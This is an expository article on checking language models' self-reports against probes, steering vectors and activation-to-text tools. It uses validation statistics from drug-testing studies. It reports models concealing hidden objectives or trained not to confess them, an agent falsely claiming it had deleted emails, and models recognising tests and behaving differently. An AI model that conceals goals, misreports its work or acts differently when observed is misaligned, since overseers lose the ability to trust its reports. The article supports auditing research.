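# Checking language model self-reports against internal and behavioral markers

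## Self-reports, markers and how their agreement is scored

A self-report is what a person or a language model says, when asked, about its own knowledge, goals, behavior or state. People who assess AI systems often ask for self-reports because they are easy to collect and because other evidence is hard to get on some matters. They ask a model whether it knows an answer, whether it has a goal its users have not seen, or how it regards its own situation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the company's tests of the model, includes the results of roughly a thousand interviews of this kind. The model rated its circumstances at 4.41 on average, on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. It also said in 93.9% of its responses that it might be answering positively only because of its training.

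Addiction medicine has long faced the same difficulty. Clinicians and epidemiologists ask people about smoking, drinking and drug use, then compare the answers with a marker, which is a measurement other than the self-report that they take as evidence of the same thing, such as a urine test. For a model, the marker might be a score computed from its internal numbers, or the rate at which it does something. No marker is perfect, but the field has established methods for scoring how well reports and markers agree, and most of them can also be used for models. The comparison is about measurement and does not imply that models resemble patients.

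In November 2009 a woman at a clinic in Phnom Penh told an interviewer that she had not used an amphetamine-type stimulant, such as methamphetamine or ecstasy, in the past two days, but her urine tested positive at the same visit. She was one of 200 young women in sex work whose answers Kab, Evans and colleagues (2012) compared with urine tests in *Testing for amphetamine-type stimulant (ATS) use to ascertain validity*. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) assigned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to book flights for a group of conference visitors. They told it to use only American Airlines, whose flights cost far more, and to keep that instruction confidential. When they later asked the model whether it had a hidden objective, its answers never disclosed one, on this task or on three others.

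Each case has a claim and a target condition, the fact that determines whether the claim is true. The target condition is recent stimulant use for the woman and a secret instruction for the model. The urine test is the marker in her case. Li and colleagues needed no marker because they had written the instruction themselves. Someone examining an unfamiliar model has no such document and must look for evidence in the model's behavior or internals.

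### What there is to look at in a model

A language model breaks text into short pieces called tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Anyone who can run a copy of the model can record its activations, but they aren't labeled with what they represent.

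A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, meant to detect one property from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a score that should be high when the property is present. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools. They ran transcripts of the agents' work through GLM-4.7-Flash, a model whose weights are public, recorded its activations at layer 27, and fitted one probe each for false claims, omissions and evasive wording. A probe's weights always come from labelled examples.

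In steering, the experimenter changes the model's activations by adding a vector, a list of numbers of the same length, while the model is running. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made one such vector by recording activations on honest and dishonest responses and taking the difference, then added it at layer 40, at every token, to push the model toward honesty. In a variant called concept injection, the experimenter adds the vector for a known concept and asks the model whether it notices anything.

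The chain of thought is the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. A model can have some control over what goes into this text, so it may not accurately reflect the underlying computation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 followed instructions about the content of its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word, more reliably than all but one earlier Claude model. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) thought it was sound to use chains of thought to label the models of their time, but were less sure about later models.

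A model organism, a term taken from biology, is a model that researchers train to have a known trait so that they can test whether a detection method finds it. The AuditBench collection has 56, all built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors such as flattery or a geopolitical loyalty. The early versions weren't useful because they often revealed their behavior when asked directly, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them further not to reveal it.

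### Four ways for a report to fail

When a self-report and a marker disagree, assuming that the marker is right doesn't explain what went wrong with the report.

The reporter may be unable to tell what the correct answer is. Kab and colleagues mention that sleep loss and confusion after stimulant use might lead a woman to misremember which day she last took the drug. A model would be unable to report a state accurately if that state had no effect on its output about it. In Mythos 5.1's interviews, 89.8% of responses include the caveat that its reports are unreliable because it lacks strong introspective abilities, but this caveat is itself a self-report. The model's responses also include the remark that training may have shaped its answers. Anthropic does not think this remark comes from advanced self-awareness, and suggests that the model may have picked it up from training data in which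 people discuss the problem.

A reporter may also know the answer and withhold it. Drug users usually do so out of shame or fear of the law. GPT-4.1 had both the secret instruction and an order not to disclose it in its context, so its denials probably did not come from ignorance. The AuditBench models confessed to their hidden behavior before the extra training and mostly stopped confessing afterwards, although the behavior remained. This suggests that the training reduced their willingness to report the behavior more than their ability to do so.

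A self-report and a marker can also disagree when both are correct, because they measure different things. Lancaster, Stockton and colleagues (2026) asked 2,059 people with HIV about their usual drinking and tested their urine for a by-product of alcohol that lasts up to five days (*Self-reported and Point-of-Care Biomarkers of Substance Use Measures Among Older Adults*). The questionnaire classed 19.7% as unhealthy drinkers, while 12.2% tested positive. Somebody who drank heavily for months and stopped two weeks ago will report unhealthy drinking and test negative, and both results will be correct. Li and colleagues found something similar after training GPT-4.1 to be more forthcoming. Questions about harm revealed hidden objectives less well than questions about objectives, in part because an objective such as booking an overpriced flight is undesirable but not obviously harmful, so a model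 that has it can correctly deny doing harm.

Models can also give generic answers, which describe AI assistants in general more than the model being asked. This problem is less familiar from clinical self-reports. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had models predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user pushes back, and compared the predictions with measured rates. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behavior at +0.24, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with their behavior at least as well, at +0.28. The self-reports were therefore somewhat accurate about AI assistants, but not especially about the model giving them.

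Generic answers can also raise false alarms. In one experiment in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor read the answers of an ordinary Llama model with no planted quirk and had to describe its hidden quirk or conclude that it had none. When the answers came from direct questions, the auditor concluded "no hidden quirk" in only 8% of draws. It usually described a goal of maximizing user engagement, which the model had made up.

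These failures produce different patterns in the data. Concealment produces false denials and hardly any false admissions, while a stock confession does the reverse. Bad memory should produce both kinds of error. When the self-report and the marker address different questions, they can disagree without either being wrong. An overall agreement rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so analyses usually start with four separate counts.

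### The two-by-two table

Kab and colleagues matched their questionnaire to the urine test. The strip could detect amphetamines for about 48 hours, so they added questions about the past two days and collected the urine at the same visit. The 200 women divide as follows.

| | Urine positive | Urine negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported use | 25 (a) | 6 (b) | 31 |
| Denied use | 3 (c) | 166 (d) | 169 |
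| Total | 28 | 172 | 200 |

Scoring the reports requires treating another measure as the truth. This measure is called the reference standard, and here it is the urine test. A gold standard is a reference standard assumed to make no errors. Urine tests are often called gold standards, but Kab and colleagues caution against relying on them exclusively because they miss some use. Comparing the reports with the urine test results gives four proportions.

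| Measure | Formula | Phnom Penh |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | a / (a + c) | 25 / 28 = 89.3% |
| Specificity | d / (b + d) | 166 / 172 = 96.5% |
| Positive predictive value | a / (a + b) | 25 / 31 = 80.6% |
| Negative predictive value | d / (c + d) | 166 / 169 = 98.2% |

Sensitivity and specificity group the women by whether they had actually used. Sensitivity is the proportion of users who reported use, and specificity is the proportion of non-users who said they had not used. The predictive values group the women by their answers instead. Positive predictive value is the proportion of women reporting use who had actually used. It has the same numerator as sensitivity, 25, so the two are easy to confuse, and confusing them is seriously misleading when few people have the target condition.

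The sensitivity estimate is based on only 28 women, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 77.8% to 100%. Two more denials among these women would have lowered the estimate by seven percentage points.

The hardest of the four cells to explain is the six women who reported use but tested negative, since most people have little reason to falsely claim illegal drug use. They may have misremembered the day, or some may have over-reported because they knew a test was coming. Kab and colleagues also suggest that the drug was too weak to show up, since Cambodia's drug control authority had found that a quarter of 151 pill samples were less than 10% pure. If weak pills are the explanation, the test missed real drug use, and 80.6% understates how far one could trust a "yes". The simple table does not allow for the possibility that every measure errs, but statisticians have methods that do.

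Papers on language models often use other names, with recall for sensitivity and precision for positive predictive value. Li and colleagues combine the two in the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The Cambodian reports would score about 0.85. GPT-4.1's reports scored 0, as would those of any reporter that never admits to anything. F1 doesn't include cell d, the number of correct denials.

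The plainest summary is the share of cases in which report and test agree, (25 + 166) / 200, or 95.5%. That figure flatters the reports. Most of the women neither used nor reported using, and two measures that both mostly come out negative will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If reports and tests had nothing to do with each other, both would be positive in 31/200 × 28/200 = 2.2% of cases and both negative in 169/200 × 172/200 = 72.7%, so the agreement to expect by chance is 74.8% after rounding. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

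κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.955 − 0.748) / (1 − 0.748) ≈ 0.82

Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Correcting for chance can make kappa much lower than raw agreement. Lancaster and colleagues found 81.7% agreement between questionnaire reports of unhealthy drinking and the alcohol test, but a kappa of 0.3. Kappa treats the two measures alike and doesn't assume either is correct. This suits their study because they regarded the questionnaire and the test as measures of different things.

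Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and was 92.9% for the women in Phnom Penh. It is useful when most tests are negative, as 172 of the 200 were in that sample. A reporter who denied everything would be right 86% of the time, but would have a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.5, which is chance.

All these measures require yes-or-no answers, but a probe returns a score, so someone has to choose a cut-off above which the score counts as positive. A lower cut-off catches more true cases but also produces more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 minus specificity) at every cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Again,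 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC can mislead because it averages over cut-offs nobody would use. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that caught only 18.9% of the positive cases at a cut-off allowing 1% false positives.

When report and marker are both matters of degree, investigators mostly measure agreement with a correlation, which noise in the marker limits. If the marker's reliability (how far repeated measurements of it agree, from 0 to 1) is r, even a flawless report can correlate with it at no more than √r. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applies this limit to people's ratings of how models behave. The ratings' reliabilities ranged from 0.31 to 0.62 depending on the trait, so the maximum correlation ranged from 0.55 to 0.78. Ratings of guardedness, roughly how cautious a model is, were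 the most reliable, but the models' own reports correlated with them at −0.14, a gap that noise in the ratings can hardly explain.

### Accuracy belongs to a report in a setting

In Phnom Penh, about nine in ten people who had used a drug said so, but that rate did not hold in Rafsanjan, a city in Iran. For *Validity of self-reported substance use*, Khalili, Esmaeili Nadimi and colleagues (2021) interviewed 607 members of a youth cohort study there face to face, asked about drug use in the past 72 hours, and tested their urine. Almost nobody falsely claimed use, and specificity was above 99% for every drug, but sensitivity was much lower.

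| Drug (research setting) | Tested positive | Of these, reported use | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opium | 33 | 13 | 39.4% |
| Methadone | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Cannabis (men) | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Amphetamines (men) | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The zero comes from a single man and deserves little weight. Khalili and colleagues explain the pattern by stigma, and the rest of the column fits that explanation. People in Iran have used opium as a medicine and for recreation for more than four centuries, and they admit to using it more readily than other drugs.

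Answers to a second question suggest that many people who denied recent use were unwilling to admit it and had not forgotten. The interviewers also asked about opium use in the past twelve months, which is easier to admit because it may have ended. Of the 33 people with a positive opium test, 19 (57.6%) reported use in that period. So six people admitted using opium in the past year but denied using it in the past three days, although their urine contained morphine.

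Summary figures hide most of this. In Rafsanjan, reports and opium tests agreed for 587 of the 607 participants (96.7%), slightly better than in Phnom Penh. The negative predictive value was 96.6%, close to Phnom Penh's 98.2%. Only sensitivity, the share of people testing positive who reported use, shows the difference between the two studies. In Rafsanjan, 61% of those who tested positive for opium denied using it, compared with 11% of the women who tested positive in Phnom Penh.

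Other Iranian figures vary even more. Ashrafi, Aminisani and colleagues (2018), in *The validity of self-reported drug use with urine test*, found a sensitivity of 15% in the north-western town of Khamene. They contrast it with 93% in an earlier study among Turkmen in the north, who use opium as a traditional medicine without stigma. Ashrafi and colleagues tested 25 people who had admitted drug use, and 22 were positive. They tested only 259 of the 1,011 who had denied it, and 32 were positive. Scaling this up to everyone who denied use gives about 125 positives, so the sensitivity is 22 / (22 + 125), or 15%. Counting only the people tested would have given 22 / 54, or 41%.

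Kab and colleagues attribute their good result partly to trust. A community organization that the women knew had recruited them, and the women understood that they would not be punished for answering honestly. The accuracy might well change under different arrangements, even for the same women and the same drug.

Models show the same dependence. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, the ordinary Llama model received a "no hidden quirk" verdict in 8% of draws under direct questioning, but in 49% and 53% under two other prompts. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gives conditions under which models' reports and behavior do agree, including that both come from the same session and that the questions concern the specific behavior. It warns that developers who overlook those conditions may draw false assurance about a model they are going to deploy.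 A figure for "the accuracy of model self-reports" means very little without the model, question and prompt used to measure it.

### Why rare conditions produce false alarms

Even with sensitivity and specificity fixed, the meaning of a positive result depends on prevalence, the share of all cases that have the target condition. Imagine a lie detector for model statements whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.84. The general formula for its positive predictive value is

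PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

On 10,000 statements, half of them lies, the detector flags 4,200 of the 5,000 lies and 800 of the 5,000 true statements, so 84% of its alarms are correct. If only 100 of the 10,000 statements are lies, which is closer to what one would hope for in ordinary use, it flags 84 of the lies and 1,584 of the 9,900 true statements. Only 84 of those 1,668 alarms, about 5%, are correct. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but most alarms in the second are false because true statements far outnumber lies.

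Test sets with equal numbers of lies and truths are common and sensible for many purposes, but the figures they produce are therefore a poor guide to how many of a user's alarms would be correct. At one lie in a hundred, with sensitivity still at 0.84, the imaginary detector would need a specificity above 99.1% for half of its alarms to be correct. Real probes' results at very low false positive rates therefore matter more than their AUROC. The AgentDecept probe at its 1% cut-off misses four-fifths of the deceptive transcripts, but if one transcript in a hundred were deceptive, about 16% of its alarms would be correct, three times the imaginary detector's share.

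The Cambodian data contain a real example. Among women who worked in entertainment venues, 5 of 139 (3.6%) tested positive, and the positive predictive value of a report was 50%. Among those who worked freelance or in brothels, 23 of 61 (38%) tested positive, and the predictive value was 88%. Kab and colleagues suspect that prevalence explains the difference, and the formula supports this. With the whole sample's sensitivity and specificity and a prevalence of 3.6%, it gives a predictive value of 49%. The match is partly luck, because the 50% comes from only three women out of six. Still, prevalence can explain the gap without assuming that women in entertainment venues made more false claims, and their specificity was in fact slightly higher.

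The same pattern appears across the literature on substance use. Santos, Strathdee and colleagues (2020), in *Psychometric properties of measures of substance use*, pooled results for 37 questionnaires and tests from 387 papers. The share of pooled estimates that reached at least 0.6 was 97% for specificity, 96% for negative predictive value and 69% for sensitivity, but only 37% for positive predictive value.

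A compact way to keep prevalence apart from accuracy is the likelihood ratio. For a positive result it is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), for a negative one (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, and in both cases

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

The imaginary detector has a positive ratio of 0.84 / 0.16 = 5.25, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 5.25 to 99, the same 5%. The negative ratio measures how much a denial changes the odds. In Phnom Penh it was about 0.11, so when a woman denied use, the odds that she had used fell to about a ninth of their previous value. In Khamene, Ashrafi and colleagues put it at 0.85, so a denial there hardly changed the odds. An admission multiplied the odds by 44 in Khamene and by 26 in Phnom Penh, so admissions can be strong evidence even where people rarely make them.

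The same formula applies to GPT-4.1's denials. Its sensitivity was zero. If it also correctly denies having a hidden objective whenever it has none, its specificity is 1 and its negative likelihood ratio is 1, so a denial doesn't change the odds that it has a hidden objective.

### Where the comparison with a drug test is weak

A drug assay can be checked without anyone's opinion about who is a drug user, because it detects a molecule whose chemistry is known. The strip that Kab and colleagues used turned positive when amphetamine or methamphetamine exceeded 1,000 nanograms per milliliter of urine. A laboratory can check a threshold like this by adding a measured amount of the drug to a clean sample. Khalili and colleagues confirmed their positive rapid tests with a second technique, thin-layer chromatography.

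A probe doesn't have this grounding, because it is itself fitted to labels. It will use whatever in the activations separates the examples labelled positive from the rest, whether or not that is the property its makers meant to detect. In AgentDecept, the labels came from another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which judged each transcript three times and also wrote extra examples where real ones were scarce. A high score shows that the probe agrees with the judge. If the judge consistently misjudges some kind of transcript, the probe may well make the same mistakes, and the table of four counts will still look excellent. This problem is worst when the labels come from the models' own self-reports, because the probe is then no check on those reports at all.

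Smith and colleagues take the objection further. Scoring a deception detector requires examples that are certainly deceptive, and they argue that nobody yet has enough of them, because the label depends on claims about what a model believes and intends. They discuss a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. It misleads Alice, but it may be responding by reflex, without aiming to make her believe anything. A model that lies in a fictional scenario may only be playing its assigned role. A prompt meant to induce lying sometimes seems to change what the model takes to be true, in which case its false statement is honest. They think training a model organism ensures the behavior but does little to settle the question of motive.

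A third weakness is that a marker may reflect states other than the model's own. Unlike a urine sample, which comes from one person, a model's activations reflect all the text it is processing, including other people's words and invented characters. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of numeric self-reports, cites work in which emotion probes tracked the emotions of any character in the text, not only the model's. This matters in practice because Anthropic lists emotion probes, alongside self-reports and behavior, among its methods for assessing the welfare of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

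Some model self-reports, however, can be checked more reliably than a patient's report of drug use. In one AgentDecept task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clear out a mailbox. It used up its quota of queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. The action log is firmer evidence than a urine test, which can miss drug use if the sample falls outside the detection window or the pills were weak. Other targets are hard to check in both fields. Santos and colleagues point out that no biological measure defines a substance use disorder, as opposed to recent use, and that existing markers are only indirect correlates of one. A model's aims resemble the disorder in this respect, while its actions resemble recent use. The four counts are as easy to fill in for aims as for actions, but for aims there is dispute over what the columns should represent.

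## What a marker measures: cut-offs, time windows and false signals

A marker has a cut-off, a time window and false signals (readings with some other cause), and any of these can make an accurate self-report look false. A urine drug test, for example, turns positive above a set concentration, detects use for a few days, and occasionally gives a positive result for reasons unrelated to the drug. Markers for language models have the same properties, but researchers know much less about them.

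### Where to put the cut-off

The body converts nicotine into cotinine, which stays in blood and saliva for days. Researchers use it to check whether people who say they have quit smoking have done so. Much research once counted anyone below about 15 nanograms per milliliter as a non-smoker, but the cut-off has since fallen. *Mobile health contingency management for smoking cessation among veterans experiencing homelessness* (Wilson, Blalock and colleagues, 2023) planned a cut-off of 15 but later lowered it to 6 because recommendations had become stricter. *Testing the feasibility of the QuitAid smoking cessation intervention* (Little, Reid and colleagues, 2024) used 3, based on earlier work in which a blood level of 3.08 distinguished smokers from abstainers with sensitivity and specificity both above 96%.

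Someone with 8 nanograms per milliliter counts as a non-smoker under the oldest of these cut-offs and a smoker under the other two. That person may smoke occasionally, may have stopped a few days ago, or may breathe smoke from people they live with. A lower cut-off identifies more light smokers but also misclassifies more non-smokers as smokers. It makes more claims of having quit look false, even though people's answers haven't changed.

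### Building a probe and setting its cut-off

For a probe, the investigator has to construct the scale as well as choose the cut-off. The simplest recipe has four steps.

1. Collect examples of two classes, such as deceptive and honest answers, run them through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer.
2. Average the activations within each class, which gives two lists of numbers, μ_D for deceptive and μ_H for honest.
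3. Subtract one from the other: w = μ_D − μ_H. This difference is the direction in which deceptive examples depart, on average, from honest ones.
4. Project each new activation h onto that direction by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up: score = w · h.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the deceptive examples averaged (3, 1) while the honest ones averaged (1, 2). Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives the weights (2, −1). With these weights, the average honest example scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0 and the average deceptive one scores 5. A new activation of (2, 0) scores 4, much closer to the deceptive average. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and many researchers replace the subtraction with logistic regression, which searches for the weights that best separate the classes.

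A probe's score has no natural unit, so the cut-off has to come from data. A common method is to run the probe on harmless text and choose the cut-off that gives a fixed rate of false alarms. With 1,000 harmless answers and a tolerated rate of 1%, the cut-off is the score that only ten of the answers exceed.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained a probe to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B, using simple factual statements that the model processed after being told to be honest or deceptive. They then tested it on cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed in a safety evaluation. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a cut-off that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive answers. Much later work starts from these probes.

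These figures are much better than the AgentDecept probe's 18.9% at the same nominal rate, but the 1% applies only to text that resembles the ordinary chat used to set the cut-off. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noticed that their probe responded far less to such chat than to honest answers in scenarios where deception was at issue. They suspected that it partly detects text related to deception, whether or not anyone is deceiving. In a deployment with many sensitive negotiations, the false alarm rate could therefore be well above 1%.

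### Time windows

Markers of substance use differ greatly in how far back they can detect use. *Identification of Alcohol Use Prior to Major Cancer Surgery* (Nicklasson, Sjödell and colleagues, 2024) gives the detection windows for three alcohol markers, and *Substance use assessment* (Binkowska, Pałczyński and colleagues, 2026) gives those for drug tests on saliva and hair.

| Marker | Sample | Period it covers |
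|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide from smoking | Breath | Hours |
| Drugs | Saliva | Up to 48 hours |
| Ethyl glucuronide (EtG), a by-product of alcohol | Urine | 30 to 70 hours |
| Phosphatidylethanol (PEth), a fat that forms in red blood cells when alcohol is present | Blood | Up to 2 weeks after heavy drinking |
| Carbohydrate-deficient transferrin (CDT), a blood protein that sustained heavy drinking alters | Blood plasma | 2 to 3 weeks |
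| Drugs | 3 cm of hair | About 3 months, except the past week |

In Wilson and colleagues' trial, the self-reports and the tests covered different periods, which may explain some of the apparent false reports. At six months, 54 veterans reported prolonged abstinence, but samples supported only 18 of those reports. Most of the other 36 veterans had given samples that indicated smoking. But the trial's definition of abstinence allowed lapses of up to six days in a row, so a veteran who had smoked the day before the test could truthfully report abstinence and still fail. Some of the 36 presumably did lie or misremember, but the trial's data can't be used to determine how many.

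A long window doesn't guarantee detection either. Binkowska and colleagues tested the hair of 75 adults in Warsaw, 40 of whom reported using cannabis in the past three months. The test was positive for 25 of those 40 and for 7 of the 35 who reported no use. With the hair test as the reference standard, the 15 people who reported use but tested negative would count as false positives, and the self-reports would have a specificity of only 65% (28 of 43). It is more likely that the test missed users than that 15 people falsely reported using cannabis. Earlier research had put the test's sensitivity at about 80% for heavy users and 55% for users in general, and in Warsaw it detected people who smoked often and in quantity more reliably than others.

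The layer and token at which an investigator reads a probe are the equivalent of a time window. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. They applied it to copies of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. On six of these models, the descriptions contained the secret word more often when the activations came from an early layer than from layer 24, the layer on which they had trained the tool. The word also appeared far more often in descriptions of activations from the start of the model's answer than from anywhere else. In another test, the model made up facts because a software tool was broken, and the descriptions were about equally likely to show signs of the fabrication at any point in the made-up passage.

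Averaging activations over many tokens therefore helped detect the fabrications, as long as the average stayed within the made-up passage, but made the secret word harder to detect. Position mattered little in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which trained 2,000 deception probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B with different settings. The choice among three layers explained 2.7% of the variation in performance and the choice of tokens 0.6%, while the instructions used to produce the training examples explained 70.6%. A reading may also change after someone asks the model about the matter.

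### False signals

Nicotine patches and gum raise cotinine, so someone who has quit smoking by using them fails a cotinine test. Wilson and colleagues therefore used self-reports and breath carbon monoxide, which comes from burning tobacco, to judge whether participants using nicotine replacement or e-cigarettes had quit smoking. Little and colleagues gave every participant patches but still tested saliva for cotinine. The patches lasted at most eight weeks and the test came at three months, when most of the cotinine from the patches should have gone.

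A false signal is manageable when investigators know its cause and have a second marker that the same cause doesn't affect. They seldom have both with probes. Emotion probes are known to be able to respond to any character in a text, but researchers are still finding new things that set off deception probes. Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe built with the standard instructions, which told the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In one example, Gemma played a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe scored the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to a breach of the assigned role, in this case telling the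 truth when the role called for a lie.

The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten test sets. On one set, in which models under pressure contradict facts they know, it had 0.374, so it ranked honest answers above lies more often than not. Natarajan and colleagues then built probes for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluff and white lies, by changing the instructions. The best single probe averaged 0.721 across all sets, while choosing the best probe for each set gave 0.797. The 0.797 is somewhat inflated because they chose the probes after seeing the results. When they chose the best probe on one half of a test set, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the match between probe and kind of deception is at least partly real.

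They conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. They also take the influence of the instructions as evidence that probes detect an intent to deceive. That inference seems weaker, because the instructions also define the two classes, so a probe that merely detected which instruction the model had received would depend on them just as much. Probes trained directly on each test set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations nearly always contained something that separated lies from honest answers. As with any probe fitted to labels, these probes may have detected something other than deception, and a probe that works on lies a model is instructed to tell may fail on lies it has been trained to tell.

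### Turning activations into text

A probe can detect only the property its maker had in mind. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a written description of an activation without anyone choosing the property first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training makes the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction as small as possible:

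loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction(description(h))‖²

The formula rewards a description if the activation can be recovered from it, whether or not the description is true or even readable. To keep the descriptions readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by another model. The finished NLAs accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

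Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. These descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English while the responses were left in the original language.

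No such record exists for whether a model believes it is being tested, a belief that may make it behave better than it otherwise would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted a transcript as test-aware if the description of any one of them referred to a test. By this rule, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced a suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, gives a rate of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% for real conversations on Claude's website.

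Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the one-in-fifty rule an arbitrary cut-off. The rule also falsely marked two of 50 ordinary coding sessions as test-aware. In both, the user was designing an evaluation.

The researchers could not check the readings against the model's actual belief, so they changed conditions that ought to affect that belief. Steering the model toward the idea of being tested raised the readings, and steering it away lowered them. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real requests lowered the readings or left them unchanged on all eleven evaluations. This is decent evidence that the readings move in the right direction, but it doesn't establish what degree of belief a reading of 20% represents.

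The method clearly missed some of the model's suspicion on one evaluation, in which the model faces replacement and has material it could use to blackmail an engineer. The model said it suspected a test more often than the NLA readings indicated. The readings sampled only fifty tokens from a response several thousand tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens right beside the stated suspicion contained no trace of it. A negative reading is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't suspect a test.

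### Reading the model or guessing from the input

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so it could work out the input text from the activation and then use its own knowledge to write something plausible about it. Its description would then add nothing to reading the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier tools, Patchscopes and LIT, for this problem. On questions such as which currency a country uses, LIT was right 64% of the time with activations from Llama 3.1 8B, and Patchscopes 38%. The same Llama model, given only the text, was also right 64% of the time.

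They then trained a model on invented facts about invented people and had the tools read its activations. Neither tool recovered any of the facts. In the reverse experiment, only the verbalizer was trained on the facts, so a faithful tool should have recovered none. LIT still gave the invented answers 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the question. In both experiments, the answers reflected the verbalizer's training rather than that of the model under study.

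These experiments didn't include NLAs, whose verbalizer receives no question that might suggest an answer, but the same doubt applies to one of the best NLA results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had acquired a hidden motive, partly from invented documents about flaws in AI training. The agents identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. But the researchers had built the NLA from a copy of the same model, so the verbalizer had its own knowledge of the documents and may have drawn on it. The source of the information may not matter to an auditor who wants to find the motive, but it does matter if the description is meant as evidence of what the model was representing at a particular moment.

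Interventions provide better evidence. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the descriptions at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. A description that was only a guess about the input would probably not have this effect.

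Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to name the age group of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. Its activations apparently contained information that it did not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so the information was already in the text and a stronger model could infer it without NLA descriptions.

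The details of a description are much less trustworthy than its theme. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compared NLA descriptions with rival accounts, using the reconstructor as judge. The true description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the rival differed in one false claim, the true description won only 60% of the time (35 cases, standard error 6.7 points), which is hardly distinguishable from guessing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found many false details, such as quotations that were not in the text, and trust claims more when they recur over several tokens.

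The evidence is mixed on whether longer training makes NLA descriptions less reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims, while Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behavior. On present evidence, an NLA is a good source of hypotheses about a model but a poor basis for contradicting a specific statement in the model's self-report.

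### What behavior and chain of thought add

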